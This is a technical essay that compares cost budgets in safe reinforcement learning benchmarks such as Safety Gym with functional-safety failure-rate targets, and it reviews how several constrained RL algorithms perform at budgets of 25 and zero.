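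Some of a policy's mistakes may not count as failures in the usual sense. A driving policy can work exactly as its developers intended and still hit a cyclist because the situation was beyond its abilities. The National Academies point to a separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, that covers this kind of risk. The European regulation also covers it by requiring automated vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk both with and without a fault. Its figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour therefore comes closest in the table to including a learned policy's mistakes. But that figure is only indicative, and it applies to the whole vehicle without specifying how much of the allowance the policy may use.

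Recent documents on AI and functional safety offer methods more than numbers. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance on deriving acceptance criteria for AI components. The certification company Nemko lists the lack of specific quantitative SIL mappings for AI among the report's limitations. The table of contents published by Standards Australia covers the two kinds of failure in separate clauses, one on vulnerability to random hardware failures and the other on designing AI systems with statistical evaluation. Much of the advice concerns the system around the AI component. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) describes a non-AI backup that takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, and redundant AI components from different teams with different training data, which are less likely to share a mistake.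 TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification and can therefore contain requirements, unlike a technical report. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, treats inadequate outputs from an AI component as a source of risk alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors.

A conventional backup moves the numerical target from the policy to equipment that engineers know how to analyse. They still have to show that the detector recognises the situations in which the policy goes wrong, and a SIL for the backup's hardware doesn't establish that.

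Developers have to set limits for learned policies themselves. Imrie and colleagues illustrate their assurance method with a simulated delivery vehicle that must cross an area containing unsafe zones and an obstacle. A hazard study for the example finds that about 20 time steps in the zones could put the cargo at substantial risk, so the vehicle may spend no more than 20 steps there. This limit is very close to the usual cost budget, but it comes from an estimate of harm and applies to each run, not the average. They also limit the probability of a collision to 0.1 per mission. According to the hazard study, collisions matter because workers would be at risk when recovering a damaged vehicle, but Imrie and colleagues do not explain why a collision in one mission out of ten would be tolerable.

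## How many orders of magnitude lie between them, and is the comparison fair?

A policy that uses its whole budget of 25 violates its safety constraint on about 4,500 time steps per simulated hour. The loosest limit for SIL 4 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If every unsafe step were a dangerous failure, the policy would exceed that limit by a factor of 450 billion, or 11.7 orders of magnitude. But an unsafe step in a benchmark is usually much milder than a dangerous failure, and under other assumptions the gap shrinks to seven orders or fewer. These figures and the conversions below are calculated, not measured on a robot.

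### From time steps to hours

The conversion depends on how long a time step lasts. This is the number of physics steps per action multiplied by the length of one physics step, according to Farama Foundation's *load quadruped model*, a tutorial on simulated walking robots. Safety Gym runs ten physics steps per action by default. Each robot's model file sets the length of a physics step. The conversion here assumes 0.002 seconds, the default in MuJoCo, the simulator on which Safety Gym runs.

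- A time step lasts 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 seconds.
- An episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds, so an hour holds 180 episodes.
- A budget of 25 per episode allows 25 × 180 = 4,500 unsafe steps per hour.
- Dividing 4,500 by 10⁻⁸ gives 4.5 × 10¹¹, or 11.7 orders of magnitude.

A different step length changes the result only slightly. With physics steps of 0.004 seconds, the hourly count would halve and the distance would fall by 0.3 orders of magnitude. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) multiplies the simulation time step in Safety-Gymnasium by 2.5 to speed up learning, following Liu and colleagues in 2022 and Wu and colleagues in 2024. If the original time step is 0.02 seconds, the new one is 0.05. An hour then holds 72 episodes of 1,000 steps, with 1,800 unsafe steps in total, and the distance is 11.3 orders of magnitude.

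In both cases the robot is in violation 2.5% of the time, or 90 seconds per hour, and only the number of time steps differs. That is a good reason not to count unsafe steps as failures, since using shorter steps raises the count without making the robot more dangerous.

### From unsafe steps to dangerous failures

If a robot crossed a forbidden area for half a second, a safety engineer would record one event, even though the crossing spans 25 steps. If the policy makes one such crossing in every episode, that is 180 events per hour, or 10.3 orders of magnitude above the SIL 4 limit.

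The same budget allows very different event rates, depending on how the unsafe steps are grouped. A policy that clips the edge of a hazard zone 25 times per episode, for one step each time, causes 4,500 events per hour. A policy that spends every step of one episode in 40 inside a zone, and otherwise never enters one, causes only 4.5. The count is harder to interpret for fragile objects such as vases, because a single knock can add cost for as long as the vase slides.

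Many excursions might do no harm. If one in 1,000 does (an invented figure), there are 0.18 harmful events per hour, or about one every five and a half hours. That rate is 7.3 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁸.

This discount is easy to apply twice. IEC 61508 targets limit the rate of dangerous failures, including those that injure no one, such as a press guard failing while the operator is away. The engineers who set a target have usually already allowed for how often people are nearby. Against a SIL, the discount is therefore legitimate only if it means that most excursions are too slight to be dangerous. It fits better with a target that limits deaths, such as the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour for automated driving. If every harmful event were fatal, the distance from that target would be 6.3 orders of magnitude.

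The table shows by how many orders of magnitude a policy that uses its whole cost budget exceeds each of three failure-rate targets. The assumptions about excursions, danger and service conditions are all invented.

| Assumption | Events per hour | Above 10⁻⁵ (loosest SIL 1 limit) | Above 10⁻⁸ (loosest SIL 4 limit) | Above 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic condition, airliner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unsafe step counts | 4,500 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 12.7 |
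| Every unsafe step counts, with time steps of 0.05 s | 1,800 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| One excursion in every episode | 180 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| One excursion in 40 episodes, lasting the whole episode | 4.5 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| One excursion in every episode, 1 in 1,000 of them dangerous | 0.18 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| The same, with excursions 1,000 times rarer in service | 0.00018 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

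The length of a time step hardly affects the gap. Grouping the steps into events can change it by three orders of magnitude, and the choice of target can change it by four. The share of excursions that are dangerous and how rarely such situations arise in service could change it by any amount, and the benchmarks provide no estimate of either. If the share of dangerous excursions alone had to account for the gap of 10.3 orders of magnitude, at most one excursion in 18 billion could be dangerous.

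Cutting the budget from 25 to 1 would severely tighten the constraint for current algorithms, but it would narrow the gap by only 1.4 orders of magnitude.

#### Per hour or per demand

The gap looks much smaller if each episode counts as one demand on the policy to stay safe. A policy that enters a hazard zone in every episode then fails on every demand, while the loosest SIL 4 limit is one failure in 10,000 demands. The gap is therefore four orders of magnitude, compared with 10.3 in the hourly calculation.

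The difference comes almost entirely from the demand rate. The two bands match at about one demand per year, but a robot in continuous operation would complete about 1.6 million episodes per year. IEC 61508 requires the hourly measure at that rate. That measure suits a robot that faces danger every 20 seconds, but few working robots do.

### What a conversion cannot correct

#### Exposure

Benchmark designers deliberately crowd the floor with obstacles, which makes sense because comparing algorithms would take far longer if the robot rarely met anything to avoid. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal* lists eight hazard zones and one vase for the level 1 task, and ten of each for level 2. The robot passes through the same obstacles repeatedly as it moves from target to target. A warehouse robot, however, may drive for hours without a person crossing its path. Converting a benchmark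 cost into a failure rate therefore requires workplace data on how much rarer dangerous encounters are in service.

Even a good estimate of exposure would not be enough, because a policy may behave differently in a new place. The National Academies describe racing drones, trained by reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed them once the track changed a little. A policy that flies worse on a new track may also avoid obstacles less reliably in a new building, although the race did not test safety. The random layouts in Safety Gym do not test this either, because the agent never faces a different kind of room.

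#### Severity

In the standard Safety Gym experiments, driving over a circle on the floor incurs the same cost per step as running into a moving object. Aviation failure-rate targets differ by four orders of magnitude between major and catastrophic failure conditions, and an engineer can't use the cost signal to choose between those targets.

Ray and colleagues describe making a system safe as keeping it away from the circumstances that lead to harm. By that description, a cost counts those circumstances but doesn't measure how often harm follows. The software lets designers change the size of each cost, so they could make a collision count 1,000 times as much as a step in a hazard zone. But the simulation produces no injuries, so the factor of 1,000 would have to come from injury data collected elsewhere.

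#### Operating time

Simulated robots keep going after a collision, and the environment resets every 20 seconds. In service, somebody would stop the robot after the first serious collision, so collisions would never reach 180 an hour. Real robots also spend time waiting and charging. If a robot can fail only while moving, and it moves for a tenth of its operating hours, its failure rate would be one order of magnitude lower than if it moved constantly.

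#### Ideal sensors

Most of the corrections so far would make the benchmark policy look safer, but accounting for real sensors and motors could make it look less safe. By default, Safety Gym calculates the robot's lidar (distance sensor) readings from the true positions of the objects, without tracing rays through the scene, so the robot detects a hazard zone behind a pillar as easily as one in the open. Each kind of object also has its own sensor reading, so the robot never mistakes a vase for a button. The default settings also add no random error to the robot's movements. A real robot with the same policy would have worse information and less precise motors, so it could violate its constraints more often.

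The comparison is therefore unfair as an estimate of how dangerous a trained policy would be, because the unknown corrections are too large, and some would raise the estimate while others would lower it. But it can fairly test whether meeting a cost budget is evidence of a low failure rate. Anyone who claims that meeting the budget is such evidence has to account for a gap of several orders of magnitude with facts about exposure and severity that the benchmark does not provide.

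### Image recognition and one error in a billion

The National Academies make a similar comparison for image recognition. They give the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, as 97.0%, citing a 2019 paper by Tan and Le. They compare this with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a "common baseline" for a safety-critical system that incorporates an algorithm. An error rate of 3% is 30 million times higher, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. A more recent classifier that cut the errors to 1% would narrow the gap by only half an order. In the same study, the National Academies report that deep learning reduced the ImageNet error from 26% to less than 3%, a large improvement that still amounts to slightly less than one order.

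The summary gives the target failure rate as 10⁻⁹ without a unit of exposure. It also expresses the target as 99.9999999% accuracy, which suggests one error per billion classifications, but the aviation target with the same exponent is per flight hour. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate gives 3,240 errors an hour. That is 12.5 orders of magnitude above a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with 7.5 if the target is per classification.

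Consecutive images are similar, so many of those errors would be the same mistake repeated, just as 25 unsafe steps may be one excursion. Not every error is dangerous, either. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error on ImageNet but would rarely matter for driving. The figure of 7.5 orders indicates that the gap is very large, but it doesn't measure how much safer the classifier must become.

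Human driving shows how much a failure rate depends on its denominator, even when everyone agrees on what to count. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, or 10⁻⁸ per mile. At an average of 40 miles per hour, that is 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, which is a guess, it is 10⁻¹⁰ per decision. The rate per decision is therefore 4,000 times lower than the rate per hour for the same safety record.

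The number of decisions a learned policy makes depends on how often the software acts. A policy that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 4,500 decisions per mile at 40 miles per hour. To match the death rate of human drivers, it could cause only about 2 × 10⁻¹² deaths per decision, yet the road would be no safer than it is with those drivers. Deaths per mile or per hour are better measures for comparing drivers with software because neither depends on that frequency.

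### The learned component and the whole system

The National Academies say that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers must design systems that meet the 10⁻⁹ target even though their learned components cannot. Engineers can add fault detection, or radar and lidar, which can work well when recognition from camera images fails. The learned component can also report how uncertain it is about each input, so that the rest of the system can take precautions when the uncertainty is high.

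How far this can go depends on how good the safeguards are. Suppose again that a policy makes 180 excursions per hour, all of them dangerous. A safeguard that misses one in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4 failures per demand, would let through 0.018 per hour. That is still 6.3 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁸ per hour. Two such safeguards would reduce the gap to 2.3 orders of magnitude, but only if they fail independently, which is doubtful for detectors trained on the same data.

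Some safeguards, such as a fence that keeps people out of the robot's area, work whatever the policy does, so where they are used the policy's cost has little bearing on injuries. A delivery robot on a pavement has no such fence, and its safeguards have to detect danger, often with learned components. If a detector misses 3% of the dangerous excursions, as a classifier with 97% accuracy might, more than five an hour will get through.

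The National Academies are less confident about safeguards of this kind than their study's main argument suggests. They note that detecting unfamiliar situations rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, in particular that the training data covers all the important ways situations can vary. They also say that learned components must be redesigned to maintain verified levels of accuracy in all the conditions where they will operate. That requirement is compatible with relying on safeguards, because engineers need to know how often and where a component fails to decide how much protection to add around it.

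#### What this excuses in a benchmark

The argument does justify setting a looser limit than 10⁻⁸ for a policy in a benchmark, because the policy doesn't have to meet the whole system's limit if other equipment will catch most of its mistakes. It also weakens the case for requiring zero cost wherever a violation could be catastrophic, since a violation may be catastrophic only if every safeguard fails as well.

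A cost budget should account for the safeguards around the policy. A designer who knows how well the safeguards work can calculate how many excursions the policy may make. If the system target is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour and the safeguard misses one dangerous excursion in 10,000, the policy may make one dangerous excursion per 10,000 hours. At 180 episodes per hour, that is one per 1.8 million episodes. If only one excursion in 1,000 is dangerous, the policy may make one excursion of any kind per 1,800 episodes. This limit is far stricter than a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode, but it applies to the policy alone, and each number behind it is open to dispute.

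The benchmarks also test policies only in isolation, which the argument doesn't justify and which the National Academies consider a general weakness of machine learning research. They call for new benchmark data sets and learning tasks, and for measures designed for particular operating scenarios, because general performance measures are usually insufficient for evaluating safety. They also want components to recognise inputs outside their competence, an ability the Safety Gym evaluation doesn't score.

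Two policies could both average 25 units of cost per episode, with one signaling its uncertainty a second before 99% of its excursions, long enough for a backup to stop the robot, and the other never signaling. If their rewards and cost rates were equal, they would rank the same in Safety Gym, but with a working backup the policy that gives warnings would complete only one hundredth as many excursions.

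## How do algorithms perform at the usual budgets and at zero?

Current algorithms can keep a simulated robot below a speed limit almost all the time. When the robot must navigate obstacles, violations usually remain common even with a cost budget of zero, and the algorithms with the fewest violations often make little progress on the task.

### Results at a budget of 25

In the first Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues compared Lagrangian versions of PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates the penalty on cost from scratch at every update. They were surprised that CPO performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods.

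*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with a speed limit and four involving navigation. Each algorithm trained for one million steps with each of five random seeds. CPO met the budget of 25 in six of the eight tasks but earned little reward in most of the navigation tasks.

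The paper's own two algorithms, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, instead multiply the reward from each step onwards by e^(−λc), where c is the step's cost and λ sets how severe the loss is. With λ = 0.05, each unsafe step takes away about 5% of the remaining reward, and 25 unsafe steps leave 29% of it. In the main experiment, λ rises from 0 to 0.9 during the first half of training, after which a single unsafe step takes away 59%. The method does not guarantee that total cost stays within any particular budget, so 25 is mainly a threshold for judging the results.

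The table gives reward and cost per episode for six of the tasks. MPO is a standard algorithm that ignores the cost.

| Task | MPO: reward / cost | CPO: reward / cost | VT-MPO: reward / cost | AS-SAC: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1,136 / 254 | 1,522 / 20.0 | 829 / 1.3 | 2,779 / 0.4 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 8,654 / 979 | 1,163 / 18.2 | 2,021 / 1.6 | 2,608 / 0.2 |
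| RacecarCircle | 1.1 / 10.8 | 1.6 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 7.3 | 26.6 / 22.6 |
| PointPush | 6.3 / 36.3 | 0.4 / 18.3 | 1.8 / 13.4 | −0.3 / 80.7 |
| PointGoal | 28.0 / 56.5 | 8.2 / 32.8 | 15.6 / 59.6 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| CarButton | 26.0 / 250 | −0.8 / 41.0 | 15.5 / 303 | 0.1 / 311 |

In the two tasks with a speed limit, both new algorithms use only a small part of the budget. On PointGoal and CarButton, they incur slightly more cost than MPO, which is not designed to avoid cost. Milosevic and colleagues report that no algorithm met the budget on either of these tasks. WCSAC, one of the older algorithms, had a typical cost of zero on PointGoal, but with an uncertainty of up to 28 units and a reward of −0.1.

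#### More training and stronger penalties

A million training steps is short for these benchmarks, so Milosevic and colleagues also trained their algorithms for three million steps on the two difficult tasks. On PointGoal, AS-SAC then met the budget with a cost of 23.3 and a reward of 18.1, about two thirds of what MPO had earned. The uncertainty on that cost is up to 11.4, so AS-SAC met the budget only narrowly. VT-MPO still exceeded the budget, with a cost of 30.3.

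On CarButton, longer training reduced AS-SAC's cost to 4.0, but its reward was −1.6. Milosevic and colleagues also list the SafePO library's best result after ten million steps, a cost of 11.9 and a reward of 0.1. Algorithms can meet the budget on CarButton, but none of these results shows an algorithm meeting it while also pressing the buttons.

Changing λ did not produce a compromise between reward and cost either. Milosevic and colleagues trained AS-SAC on CarButton with λ fixed at 0.005, and it earned a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 232. With λ at 0.1, reward and cost were both 0.0, as they would be for a robot that never moved. Raising λ to 0.2 brought the cost back up to 143 while the reward stayed near zero, so a heavier penalty did not reliably make the robot safer. They call this a "phase transition", in which the policy either earns reward and ignores the constraint or satisfies the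 constraint and earns almost nothing.

HalfCheetah responded much more smoothly. Raising λ from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the cost from 2.2 to 0.3 and the reward by only 5%.

### Eleven algorithms with a target of zero

Wagner and colleagues report the most detailed results for a budget of zero. They set the cost limit of ten existing SafePO algorithms to zero and compared them with their own algorithm, SB-TRPO.

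Five of the seven tasks are navigation tasks at level 2, the hardest level. One is CarCircle, in which a wheeled robot earns reward by circling quickly without crossing a boundary. The other four are the Push and Goal tasks, each with the Point robot and the Car robot. The remaining two tasks set a speed limit for a hopping robot and a swimming robot. Each algorithm had five training runs of 20 million steps.

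The table gives the results for SB-TRPO. The last column is the mean cost divided by the share of episodes with a violation, which assumes that both figures describe the same episodes.

| Task | Reward | Mean cost | Violation-free share | Mean cost of an episode with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 7.5 | 0.28 | 0.99 | Too few violations |
| PointPush | 0.43 | 8.0 | 0.79 | 38 |
| CarPush | 0.53 | 14 | 0.71 | 48 |
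| PointGoal | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 56 |
| CarGoal | 2.1 | 18 | 0.66 | 53 |
| HopperVelocity | 860 | 0.00028 | 1.0 | Too few violations |
| SwimmerVelocity | 49 | 0.87 | 0.98 | Too few violations |

SB-TRPO would satisfy the usual budget of 25 in all seven tasks. Yet on PointGoal, about 32% of its episodes contain a violation, and those episodes have an average cost of 56, more than twice the budget. The mean across all episodes is only 18 because the other 68% have zero cost.

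#### What safety costs in reward

Reward and violations go together closely in the PointGoal results. The table omits three of the eleven algorithms, each of which does worse on both reward and violation-free share than at least one listed algorithm.

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | Violation-free share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.34 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 |
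| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 |
| RCPO | 0.00 | 12 | 0.85 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 |

Each reduction in violations comes with less reward. In the Goal task, reward mainly measures progress towards the target, so a robot that never moved would score zero. It would also incur no cost unless it started in a hazard zone. CPO and its variant C-TRPO therefore do worse than a motionless robot on both measures. Whenever they can't meet the cost limit, they update the policy only to reduce cost, and at a limit of zero these updates make up much of their training. In videos of the Car robot in the same task, CPO and C-TRPO keep away from the area containing the targets and obstacles, while SB-TRPO steers slowly around the obstacles.

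Of all eleven algorithms, including the three left out of the table, seven have a mean cost below 25 on PointGoal. A benchmark with the usual budget would count all seven as safe, although each has a violation in between 12% and 32% of its episodes. It would then rank them by reward and put SB-TRPO first, even though SB-TRPO has violations in more of its episodes than the other six.

Wagner and colleagues could also trade safety for reward within SB-TRPO. One variant uses a learned estimate of future reward and cost in place of the totals observed in each episode. On PointGoal, this raised the safe reward, which counts episodes with a violation as zero, from 1.6 to 5.0, but lowered the share of episodes without a violation from 0.68 to 0.51. When they instead varied the cost reduction required at each update, reward and the violation-free share changed along a nearly straight line. They found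 no point in the range they tested where the remaining violations could be removed with only a small loss of reward.

#### How good is SB-TRPO?

Wagner and colleagues say that SB-TRPO consistently does best on either safe reward or violation-free share, but this depends on which algorithms they include in each comparison. They compare safe reward only among algorithms with a violation-free share of at least 50%, and violation-free share only among those with positive reward. Without the 50% minimum, FOCOPS would have the highest safe reward in both Goal tasks, even though about two thirds or more of its episodes had violations.

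Excluding FOCOPS is reasonable, but the 50% threshold is as arbitrary as a budget of 25 and an odd choice for critics of positive budgets. Safe reward is also flawed when an algorithm does badly at the task, because a robot with a negative reward can improve its score by hitting something.

Still, SB-TRPO is the only algorithm in the comparison with positive reward and a violation-free share above 0.65 in all seven tasks. Its results on PointPush and PointGoal are better than those of algorithms that reach similar safety by abandoning the task. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use. They also found that SB-TRPO kept improving on another task, PointButton, when they extended training by 125%, so it may be able to score higher.

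#### How many episodes are behind the scores?

The number of episodes behind each violation-free share is unclear. Wagner and colleagues define the share in their appendix as an average over N episodes but do not give the value of N there. They average reward and cost over the last 50 episodes during training.

On HopperVelocity, the reported standard deviation of the cost (0.00208) is more than seven times the mean (0.00028). The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can't exceed about 2.2 times their mean, so the figures must combine more than one average per run. If each share came from 50 episodes in each of five runs, a score of 1.0 would be compatible with a violation every few hundred episodes. The HopperVelocity score is rounded, because a mean cost above zero requires at least one violation.

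Wagner and colleagues also collected these episodes while the policies were still changing and choosing actions partly at random to explore. A finished policy without that randomness could be safer or less safe.

Averages over five runs can also hide large differences between the runs. On HopperVelocity, TRPO-Lagrangian has a violation-free share of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is about what would result if three runs had no violations and two had violations in every episode. A policy deployed from one of those runs could therefore be very safe or very unsafe.

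### Raising the budget from 0 to 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the ten existing algorithms with a limit of 15, on four of the seven tasks, to see how much the limit matters. The table gives the safe reward and violation-free share for two of those algorithms.

| Task | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 | C-TRPO, limit 0 | C-TRPO, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.96 / 0.99 | 8.3 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.97 | 11 / 0.69 |
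| PointPush | −1.2 / 0.77 | 0.24 / 0.61 | −1.4 / 0.83 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
| PointGoal | −1.3 / 0.86 | 0.29 / 0.69 | −2.2 / 0.88 | 1.2 / 0.66 |
| SwimmerVelocity | −3.8 / 0.99 | 0.0014 / 0.001 | −18 / 0.97 | 0.05 / 0.0092 |

The effect of a positive budget is clearest in SwimmerVelocity, where a violation means exceeding a speed limit. With a budget of zero, CPO completed 99% of its episodes without a violation. That fell to 0.1% with a budget of 15, even though 15 unsafe steps are only 1.5% of a 1,000-step episode.

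The CarCircle results for two of the four algorithms contradict Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that the higher limit brought little extra reward on the easier tasks. CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, even though both had far more episodes that counted as zero. The conclusion fits the two Lagrangian algorithms, TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, whose safe reward fell. On SwimmerVelocity, safe reward can't be used to test the conclusion, because it is close to zero for any algorithm that has a violation in nearly every episode.

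The PointGoal results are also less favourable to a limit of zero than Wagner and colleagues suggest. With a limit of 15, C-TRPO reaches a safe reward of 1.2 and a violation-free share of 0.66, and RCPO reaches 1.0 and 0.71. SB-TRPO reaches 1.6 and 0.68. The two older algorithms therefore achieve much of what SB-TRPO does on this task when trained with a positive limit. This supports using a positive limit for training, but not as a specification.

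### Adding a safety margin

An earlier attempt to eliminate violations, *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), kept the limit at zero but changed the cost function. It started from the observation that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian could bring the average cost down to 0.5 when the limit was 0.5, but not to zero when the limit was zero. Their costs hovered around the limit, and because costs can't be negative, they could only miss a limit of zero by exceeding it.

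The first remedy was a negative limit, which no policy can satisfy. With a limit of −1, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero.

Next, the robot received a cost for every step that brought it closer to the nearest obstacle. PPO-Lagrangian then came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward. CPO reached zero violations quickly, but its reward fell.

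AutoCost automatically searches for a better cost function. It starts with 50 random functions, each a neural network with 41 parameters, and adds each one to the original cost. It trains CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with every candidate, keeps the 10% that lead to the fewest violations, and randomly changes those to produce the next 50. Once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, it selects among them by reward.

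The winning function adds a cost when the robot is right next to a hazard zone, which in effect makes the zone larger. Neither algorithm reduced the combined cost to zero, but their remaining errors fell in the extra margin, so the original cost reached zero. A hand-set margin three times the basic size also eliminated violations but left much less reward.

He et al. found the function by searching on a single task, in which the Point robot had to reach targets among hazard zones. The function also worked in three combinations of task and obstacle that the search had not used. With the Car robot, both algorithms again reached zero violations. With the four-legged Doggo robot, only PPO-Lagrangian did, and CPO earned no meaningful reward with or without the added cost.

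According to the abstract, there were zero violations in all environments and performance was comparable to that of the original algorithms. But in the experiments, CPO failed on Doggo, and the added cost lowered reward for both algorithms, as the paper acknowledges.

The zeros also need some caution. He et al. plot costs averaged over five runs, so a rare violation would be hard to see. In the tasks with hazard zones, the cost of a step is how deep the robot is in the zone. A robot that clips the edge incurs almost no cost, whereas the standard Safety Gym experiments assign it a full unit. Zero on this scale is therefore weaker evidence than a violation-free share of 1.0 would be.

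The safety margin is still the most promising of these approaches for navigation, but it reduces reward. The tasks in *AutoCost* also had only one kind of obstacle at a time, whereas the level 2 Goal tasks combine hazard zones with vases.

### Which tasks come close to zero?

Apart from the *AutoCost* results, the tasks with near-zero cost are mostly CarCircle and those with a speed limit. The rule in these tasks concerns the robot's own speed or its position relative to a fixed boundary. It is the same in every episode, and the robot can obey it through one consistent change in behaviour, such as moving a little slower. In the Goal, Push and Button tasks, the obstacles are in new places each time, so the robot has to recognise them and plan a way around them. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the cost signal is also too sparse in these tasks, since near misses add nothing to the cost.

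A fixed boundary alone does not guarantee near-zero cost. In Milosevic and colleagues' RacecarCircle tests, the only algorithm that both met the budget and earned a substantial reward had a cost of 22.6. Near-zero cost is less impressive in their humanoid task, where even PPO and MPO, which ignore cost, averaged only 1.3 and 1.2 units after a million steps. The humanoid had probably not yet learned to run fast enough to break the speed limit.

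An agent trained under a speed limit need not lose much reward beyond what the limit itself rules out. On HalfCheetah, AS-SAC gets only 30% of MPO's reward, but MPO gets that reward by running faster than the limit allows. The best SafePO result on the same task, after ten times as much training, has a reward of 3,337 at a cost of 1.1. AS-SAC reaches 78% of that reward at a cost of 0.2. On Ant and the humanoid, it reaches 84% of the best SafePO reward, also at a cost below 1.

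An algorithm can have a mean cost well below one unit and still violate its constraint frequently. On SwimmerVelocity, the algorithm P3O has a mean cost of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for SB-TRPO, and earns more than twice SB-TRPO's reward. But P3O breaks the speed limit in 12% of its episodes, usually for a step or two, while SB-TRPO breaks it in only 2%, for about 40 steps at a time.

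## Why does learning get harder as violations become rare?

A reinforcement learning algorithm reduces violations by comparing episodes that contain them with episodes that don't. As its policy becomes safer, it has fewer violations to learn from. At failure rates close to those in safety standards, an ordinary training run would usually contain no violations.

### How many violations a training run contains

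If each episode has a violation with probability p, n episodes include np violating episodes on average. When p is small, an estimate of p from those episodes has a typical relative error of about 1/√(np). The estimate is therefore typically off by about 10% with 100 violating episodes and by about 50% with only four.

Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. They updated each policy 1,000 times, using 20 new episodes each time. The table shows the arithmetic for a run of that size.

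| Chance of a violation per episode | Expected violating episodes in 20,000 | Relative error of the estimate | Updates that see no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 7% | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 22% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 71% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 | 707% | 99.998% |

The relative errors are underestimates because they are calculated as if the policy stayed the same for all 20,000 episodes. The policy changes at every update, so only the latest episodes show how the current policy behaves.

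When violations occur in one of every 1,000 episodes, most updates use 20 episodes with no violations. The few batches that include a violation usually have just one, which gives an estimated rate of 5%, fifty times the true rate. The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is either zero or far too high. An episode with a violation also contains 1,000 actions, and a single example does little to show which of them caused the violation.

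*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same loss as a smaller effective sample size, which depends on the share of episodes that incur any cost. If the cost is energy consumption, nearly every episode incurs some, and the relative variance of the cost estimate falls in inverse proportion to the number of episodes, however strict the constraint. If only one episode in 1,000 incurs a cost, 1,000 episodes give an effective sample size of about one.

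Ray and colleagues wrote in 2019 that standard learning algorithms with no model of the environment or store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

A shortage of violating episodes can't explain the poor results on today's navigation tasks, though. SB-TRPO has a violation in about 32% of its PointGoal episodes, so a typical update uses about six violating episodes out of 20. Wagner and colleagues blame noisy gradient estimates and the sparse cost signal. Even a batch with several violations contains little information about how to avoid them, because near misses incur no cost. A shortage of violating episodes would be a further obstacle for a policy that had already become much safer.

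### Lagrangian methods: a weight that cannot fall

After each update, a Lagrangian method changes the weight λ on cost by

η × (measured average cost − d),

where η is a step size and d is the budget. With a budget of zero, this change is never negative.

Suppose η is 0.01 and a poor policy averages 50 units of cost over the first 100 updates, which raises the weight by 50. The policy then improves until it violates the constraint in one episode out of 1,000, incurring 50 units each time. Its average cost is now 0.05, so the weight rises by only 0.45 over the remaining 900 updates. The final weight therefore depends almost entirely on its starting value and the first 100 updates.

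A weight of 50 may be too small to remove the last violations. If the risky behaviour adds 5 units of reward per episode and its expected cost is 0.05, the weight must exceed 100 for the penalty to be larger than the reward. At the current rate of increase, reaching 100 would take about 100,000 more updates. In general, the weight needed grows in proportion to 1/p for the same gain in reward, while the expected increase per update shrinks in proportion to p.

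A weight can also be too large. Algorithms improve gradually from a poor starting policy, and the quickest way for a robot that still moves badly to reduce a heavily weighted cost is to stop moving. It then gathers no experience of moving safely, and the weight never comes down to encourage it to try again. In theory, a large weight does no harm in a problem with finitely many states and actions where zero cost is achievable, because above some value of the weight, the best policy is always the one with the highest reward among those with zero cost.

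Wagner and colleagues ran the existing algorithms with the SafePO library's default settings, so their main comparison doesn't measure how much the starting weight matters in practice.

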